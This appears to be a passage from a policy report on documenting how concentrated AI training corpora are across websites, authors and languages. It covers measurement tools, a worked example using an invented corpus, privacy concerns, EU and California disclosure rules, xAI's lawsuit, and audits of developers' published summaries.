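| Membership lookup | A passage | Whether the corpus probably contains it | Building a compact filter | Sources, authors and number of copies |
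| Topic and format labels | Text and address of a page | One topic and one format | Running a classifier on every page | Authors; pages that fit several labels |

*What's In My Big Data?*, a toolkit from Elazar and colleagues, can both count and search the contents of a corpus. To count, it splits the corpus among many processors, adds up the tokens for each domain in each part, and combines the totals. The researchers used it to analyse more than 35 terabytes on a machine with 224 processors and 882 GB of memory. Only five of their ten corpora included web addresses, so they couldn't count domains in the other five.

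Some counts, such as how often each ten-word sequence appears, would take too much memory, so the toolkit stores a short code for each sequence instead. Two different sequences occasionally get the same code, and the toolkit then wrongly combines their counts. A larger table of codes makes this rarer but uses more memory.

The search function uses an index of the words in each document. Someone looking for one writer's work could search for "by Jane Smith", but the results would include pages by every writer with that name and exclude any page whose byline the corpus builders had removed.

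Data Portraits, a 2023 proposal by Marone and Van Durme, would let people check whether a passage is in a corpus without downloading the corpus. The method uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each piece of text, $k$ hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a piece later, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, that exact piece isn't among those stored. If all are 1, it probably is, although other pieces may have set those bits. With $n$ pieces and $m$ bits, the chance of a false match is about

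$$\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

A Bloom filter with ten bits per piece of text and seven hash functions has a false-match rate of 0.8%. If each piece has 50 characters, the filter takes up about 2.5% as much space as the plain English text. A writer who finds ten consecutive pieces of an essay can be almost certain that the corpus contains the passage, because ten false matches in a row are extremely unlikely. But the writer won't know how many copies there are or which websites they came from. A lookup would also miss an edited copy if the edits changed every piece.

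Topic and format labels describe what kind of writing a corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics and 24 formats, then had language models label about a million pages. They used those labels to train classifiers with 140 million parameters, small enough to run on 200 billion tokens. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the language models had trouble telling them apart, so the categories partly reflect what models can distinguish. Each page gets only one topic, even if it's about both health and law.

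More detailed labels take more computing time. Idahl and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on H100 processors to label the 122 million documents in RefinedGAW with 18 properties, such as audience level and commercial bias. At that rate, ten billion documents of similar length would take about 160,000 hours.

### A one-page concentration record

Makers could use these tools to fill in a short standard record. As an example, take an invented corpus of 100 billion tokens. Its largest domain is a question-and-answer platform with 4 billion tokens. Nine other domains have 1 billion each, another 90 have 100 million each, and the remaining 780,000 have 100,000 each. The sum of squared shares is

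$$0.04^2 + 9(0.01)^2 + 90(0.001)^2 + 780{,}000(0.000001)^2 \approx 0.00259,$$

so the effective number of domains is about 386. The full record might look like this:

| Line | Entry | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 domains | 13% of tokens | Finding dominant websites | A platform may host thousands of writers |
| Top 100 domains | 22% of tokens | Seeing how far dominance extends | One company may own many domains |
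| Effective number of domains | 386 | Comparing corpora | Depends almost entirely on the ten largest domains |
| Author shares | Names on 10% of tokens; top 100 names have 20% of those | Finding prolific writers | A name may not be a person, and named text may be unusual |
| Icelandic | 0.15% of tokens; largest domain has 67% of them; effective number 2.2 | Finding languages that depend on one source | Software may mislabel the language |
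| Near-duplicates | 8% of tokens | Finding text with extra weight | Depends on the similarity threshold |
| Repetition | Three passes over the platform, one over the rest; platform gets 11.1% of training; effective number 76 | Measuring what the model trains on | Overstates how much the platform's users wrote |
| Filter losses | Kept 25% of all tokens, 80% of the platform's and 10% of personal blogs' | Seeing which sources the filters favoured | Some of the lost text may be spam |

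A full record would have a line for every language, not only Icelandic.

The last two lines show how the platform came to dominate. Before filtering, it had 5 billion of 400 billion tokens, or 1.25%. The filters kept 80% of its text but only 25% of the total, which raised its share to 4%. They also reduced the share of personal blogs by 60%. Training on the platform's text three times raised its share to $12/108$, or 11.1%, and cut the effective number of domains from 386 to 76. A reader who saw only the domain shares in the finished corpus would miss most of this.

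The author line covers only a tenth of the corpus. The top 100 names account for 2 billion tokens, or 2% of the corpus, and the people behind them may also have written some of the unnamed text. A name can also stand for many people. For example, the top name might have 300 million tokens, over seven times the output of the prolific writer in the earlier examples, because it is "admin", the default on thousands of unrelated blogs. The record should therefore also state how many websites each top name appears on.

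The Icelandic line shows that one news archive supplies 100 million of the 150 million Icelandic tokens. The overall figures don't show this dependence because the archive is only 0.1% of the corpus and isn't among the ten largest domains.

RefinedGAW's documentation already includes several of these lines. Idahl and colleagues report the largest domains' shares of both tokens and documents, and warn users not to treat the dataset as an even sample of German universities. They also report that 45% of the documents are in German, but only 33% of the tokens. They list the losses at each step. Failed extraction and a minimum length requirement removed 58% of the 1.88 billion captured web pages, and deduplication removed 86% of the rest. Unusually, they recorded the address and date of every removed copy, so users can still find out how often each text appeared.

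### Privacy, platforms and outdated records

Calculating author shares could put writers at risk, because it requires linking each text to a person, and the resulting list could expose the owner of a pseudonym. Replacing names with codes helps only if the codes depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone could run a known name through the same program and search the list for the code it produces.

Summary figures can also identify people in small groups. If a record shows that one person wrote 57% of the text in a language with few writers online, readers may know who that person is. Bender and Friedman suggest asking people for permission to publish such details. Tech Policy Lab advises reporting on the dataset as a whole and giving ranges for small groups. A record could show, for example, that between one and ten people wrote most of the text in that language.

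Some writers want recognition more than privacy. Wührl and colleagues point out that people who write to become known as experts need readers to know whose ideas they are using. A record of each writer's share without names wouldn't help them, but it could help in bargaining over payment for a whole group, since a blanket licence doesn't necessarily require tracing each sentence to its author.

Platforms often know which account wrote each post, even when the crawled page shows no name. A platform could calculate $h_j$, the chance that two tokens from its site have the same author, and publish only that number. This would fill the largest gap in the domain figures without naming anyone, although it would be based on accounts rather than people.

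Any record of who wrote a dataset becomes outdated when the data change. Wührl and colleagues describe how some users of the programming site Stack Overflow began deleting their contributions after the site announced a deal with an AI company. Crawls made before and after such a protest could contain different mixes of authors.

Filtering an existing dataset has a similar effect. A record for FineWeb, for example, would be a poor guide to FineWeb-Edu. Tech Policy Lab recommends a new data statement for each version of a dataset. But if one team builds dataset B from A and another builds C from B, the Lab asks the makers of C to document only B as a source. To find out where the text originally came from, readers may have to go back through the documents for each earlier dataset, and they may not be able to if one is missing.

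### Do people complete and use the documents?

Researchers have often left out even basic information. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of language-technology papers from 2009 and 2015. Between 33% and 81% of the papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

A larger study by Liang and colleagues looked at model cards, which are similar documents for models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the study analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and found that 44.2% of models had a card. A model's documentation page on Hugging Face is its card, so the percentage presumably refers to a larger set of models. The percentage is now mainly of historical interest, and a model can have a card that says little about its training data.

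In a newer audit, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for the summaries of training content that EU law requires and found only five by 12 January 2026. Their method scores each summary on 242 points, of which 46 concern crawled text. The criteria include correctness, but outsiders can't check most token counts without the data.

Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often copied a finished data card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which spread errors from one card to the next. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, but readers wanted to know whether missing information was unknown or secret. A concentration record should therefore have separate entries for "unknown", "withheld" and "not applicable". Calculating its figures directly from the data would also prevent some copying errors.

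There is less evidence on whether people use the documents. When Pushkarna and colleagues asked 30 experts for examples of excellent documentation, none could give one, although they quickly thought of bad examples. Wiegand and colleagues found that many researchers seemed unaware of the peculiarities of the abuse datasets they used. Two teams had reported that adding author information improved their abuse detectors, but they had tested this only on the collection in which three accounts wrote most of the abuse. The collection's makers had given an unusually good account of how they gathered the tweets, which helped Wiegand and colleagues find the problem but didn't prevent other researchers from overlooking it.

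### Capping and reweighting

The simplest way to reduce a source's dominance is to cap how much text it contributes. In the invented corpus, limiting every domain to 1 billion tokens would remove 3% of the text and raise the effective number of domains from 386 to about 860. A limit of 100 million tokens would remove 12% of the text and raise the effective number to about 7,700.

But capping domains can be unfair to authors. If 100,000 people wrote the platform's 4 billion tokens, the first cap would discard three quarters of their text because they share a web address. A cap on each author would avoid this, but it requires reliable author names.

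Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author in datasets like the tweet collection. A limit of 100 racist tweets per author would leave only about 120 of the collection's roughly 1,930 racist tweets. A limit can keep one person from dominating the data, but text by other people would still have to be collected.

Reweighting keeps the text but changes how often the model trains on each part. Wettig and colleagues used it to adjust the mix of topics and formats, which raised their small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. Adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised it to 56.2%. They limited the increase in any topic or format's weight to 6.5 times to avoid running out of documents. They didn't measure how reweighting affected the number of authors or domains.

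Reweighting can even increase concentration. Developers who want a model to learn small languages often sample each language in proportion to its share raised to a power below 1. Suppose the developers of the invented corpus used a power of 0.5 and treated everything except Icelandic as one language. Icelandic's share of training would rise to

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.0015}}{\sqrt{0.0015}+\sqrt{0.9985}} \approx 3.7\%.$$

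The news archive supplies two thirds of the Icelandic text, so giving Icelandic more weight would raise the archive's share of training from 0.1% to about 2.5%, more than any domain except the platform. Capping the archive first would reduce this effect, but the model would then have to train on the remaining Icelandic text many more times. Collecting text from more Icelandic writers would be better for the language and the balance of sources, though it would take far more work than changing a weight.

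## What the law requires and what developers disclose

Datasheets and data statements are voluntary. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about training data, but neither requires them to report how concentrated that data is among writers.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of open-source models. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained it on. The required format is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), dated 24 July 2025. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but the amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

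| Source of data | What developers must disclose | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Names and links for large datasets, a description of the rest | Websites within each dataset |
| Licensed data | Whether they have licences, and for text, images or other content | Publishers' names |
| Pages they crawled themselves | Crawler names, dates, types of site, a list of the largest domains | Each domain's share, authors, individual pages |
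| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | How much there is |
| Other data, including human ratings | A description | The number of raters |

The Commission presents this as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Developers don't have to publish the exact mix of sources or list individual works. They report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. C4 and Olmo 3's pretraining mix would fall in the same range, although Olmo 3's mix is 38 times as large.

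The list of domains is the part most relevant to concentration. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list uses short addresses such as example.com, so all the blogs on blogspot.com would appear as one entry.

The list covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone else to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that got all its web pages from there wouldn't have to name any websites. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type. If the six collections in Olmo 3's mix were separate public datasets, its developers would have to name three of them but could leave out the mathematical web pages, arXiv and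 Wikipedia.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. The AI Office, the Commission body that implements the Act, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a developer used a particular book or article. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a website that isn't on the list.

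### What a list of domains could show

If a large developer had crawled C4's 15.7 million websites itself, it would have to name the largest 10%, or 1.57 million sites. The largest quarter of C4's sites hold at least 87% of the tokens, so the largest tenth must hold at least a third, and probably much more. The developer's list would include Willison's blog and Tietze's smaller personal site. A small firm with the same crawl would have to name only the 1,000 largest sites, which hold about 8% of the tokens, and its list would include neither.

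Bloggers could still use such lists to check for their own sites, and researchers could use them to see whether different companies crawl the same large websites or which news sites they use for a small language. Researchers could also estimate how many domains a large developer had crawled from the length of its list, which contains a tenth of them.

But the template doesn't require developers to report each domain's size, so the list can't show how concentrated the text is. Suppose two developers each crawl 1,000 domains and publish the same 100 names. In one crawl, all the domains could be almost equal in size, for an effective number of about 1,000. In the other, one domain could supply 80% of the text while the rest split the remainder almost equally, for an effective number of about 1.6.

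Researchers could estimate the sizes from the public Common Crawl statistics that Hagar and Bandy compiled, but a company's own crawler may collect far more or less from a site than Common Crawl does. The ranking also combines text with images, audio and video, so a video site could rank near the top while supplying hardly any text. It is based on how much data the developer collected from each site, so it doesn't show how many times the model trained on that data.

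Even if the list gave each domain's share, it wouldn't show how many people wrote the text on each site. For post-training, where a small group is more likely to matter, developers must describe any data from human raters but don't have to say how many raters there were. InstructGPT's developers could have met this requirement without revealing that they had hired only about 40.

### What developers have published

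The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. It found five in January 2026 and 39 by early August. By early December it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). It had graded 64 of these and was still evaluating the rest.

The Lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this analysis preliminary. The count could be too high because summaries are hard to find and the EU allows one summary to cover several models if their training content is described identically. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the Lab acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might not need its own if it is based on Luna.

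To grade a summary, an evaluator scores it point by point, marking each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second person checks the scores. As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, more important points count for more. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. These are some of the grades:

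| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

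Several small developers of open models did well, while the largest companies got mostly Cs and Ds. However, a summary can get a high grade without revealing how much text each website supplied. The Lab ignores questions that don't apply to a model, so a developer with simpler data has less to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trained one of its models only on licensed data, and its summary scored well although the template requires little detail about licences. Apertus and SmolLM3 got full marks for transparency about crawled data, and the Lab treated the usefulness of that section as not applicable, presumably because their developers used datasets that other people had crawled.

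Large developers that run their own crawlers should have published lists of domains. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The grades from December don't show whether any provider has added a list since then.

The August review also found that most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which versions they used. This makes it hard to work out the missing domains from public data, because each monthly crawl contains different pages. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

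The companies have said little publicly about these gaps. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January report by the news outlet Euractiv in which Google and OpenAI said they were working on understanding the requirements. Mistral did not respond. The researchers also contacted four providers whose summaries they had assessed. Only the Apertus team had replied when the researchers wrote their paper. It accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. The Lab later gave Apertus v1.5 a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original version.

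Some of the omissions may reflect confusion over a new format. Even Blankvoort and colleagues had trouble working out the ideal answer for some fields. But confusion doesn't explain the missing lists of domains, because the template specifies how to rank the domains, where to cut off the list and how to write the addresses. According to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply.

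### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of the data used to train generative AI systems released in 2022 or later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics these summaries must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. The law doesn't explicitly require a list of websites or individual works, and it doesn't require each source's share of the data.

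The law also doesn't make clear how much detail it requires, because it asks for a "high-level summary" without defining the term (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

The first disclosures were very general. In its disclosure, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These categories don't show whether OpenAI's partners supplied 1% of the text or half of it.

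xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also published a disclosure based on broad categories, but it sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation, violates its freedom of speech by compelling it to describe how it builds Grok, and is too vague.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but to get the law suspended, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

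xAI appealed. In MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argues that "consumer curiosity", the only purpose it says California gave the lower court, can't justify the law. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge their likely biases. It also argues that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal.

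The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal will decide only whether to suspend the law, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Still, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear the ruling could weaken other disclosure laws across the United States.

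### Later models often disclose less

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* compared the pretraining documentation for 41 entries from 17 model families, with each entry covering either one release or several variants documented together. The comparison used 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used.

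The average entry met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. Most gave the size of the corpus, but few described its contents:

| Criterion | Entries that met it |
|---|---|
| Size of the data | 37 of 41 |
| Five largest public datasets | 9 of 41 |
| Proportions of domains, such as news, code and social media | 3 of 41 |
| Proportions of languages | 2 of 41 |

Olmo 3 is one of the three that met the criterion for domains.

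The researchers also compared consecutive releases in the same family. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its first three entries to 5, 4 and then 3. Meta's went from 10 for Llama 1 to 6 for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. The documentation for Llama 1 named seven sources and gave the share of each, including 4.5% each for books and Wikipedia. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources.

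Some entries failed a criterion even though the developer had disclosed useful information. Meta said that Llama 3.1's data were about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but these categories were too broad to meet the criterion for domains. None of the 14 entries with publicly available or reproducible data met the language criterion, although outsiders could calculate the proportion of each language from the data. The researchers credited earlier documentation only if the developer had explicitly said that it still applied, so some of the lower scores could reflect missing references to old reports.

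The sample has no models available only through a company's own service, such as Claude, so the results don't show whether those companies disclose less than before. The index covers developers more broadly. *What Carries Forward?* reports that the index's 2024 edition showed improvements in transparency, but the 2025 edition showed new declines and continuing gaps in information about data and computing power.

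### The case for withholding information

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their data secret. They spend time and money finding good text, and xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

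The experiments by Wettig and colleagues support part of this argument. Changing only the mix of topics and formats improved their small model, so a competitor that knew the exact proportions in a successful corpus could avoid a lot of experimentation. The argument is weaker for a list of large public websites, since any competitor can crawl them. The name of an unusually good but obscure site could still be valuable.

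The strength of xAI's trade-secret argument depends on how much detail California demands. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published general summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance would reveal a valuable secret. But xAI has a stronger argument about older models, because it may have chosen their data before the law existed and expected to keep that information confidential. Sokhansanj also points to another California law, SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety information they publish.

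Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. If a company names its sources, rightsholders can more easily find out whether it used their text, and even a company that expects to win may have to pay for a long defence. The AI Accountability Lab's August review found that none of the summaries mentioned data sources that were the subject of lawsuits over AI training. It gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of users' comments. Anthropic's summaries contained no information about which domains it had scraped.

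This fits the idea that companies withhold names to avoid legal trouble, but doesn't prove it. The same is true of Meta's switch from naming its sources for Llama 1 to describing them vaguely for Llama 2. Competition could explain both, and the audit of the 41 entries did not examine developers' motives.

The risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to weaken the EU rule, because one of the rule's stated purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. Keeping training data secret may only delay disclosure, since courts can order companies to reveal it. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

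Both objections apply mainly to naming sources. Developers could publish the effective number of domains and the combined share of the ten largest without naming any of them. These figures would show how concentrated the text is by domain, which the EU's list does not, and would give competitors and rightsholders much less to use than the list would.
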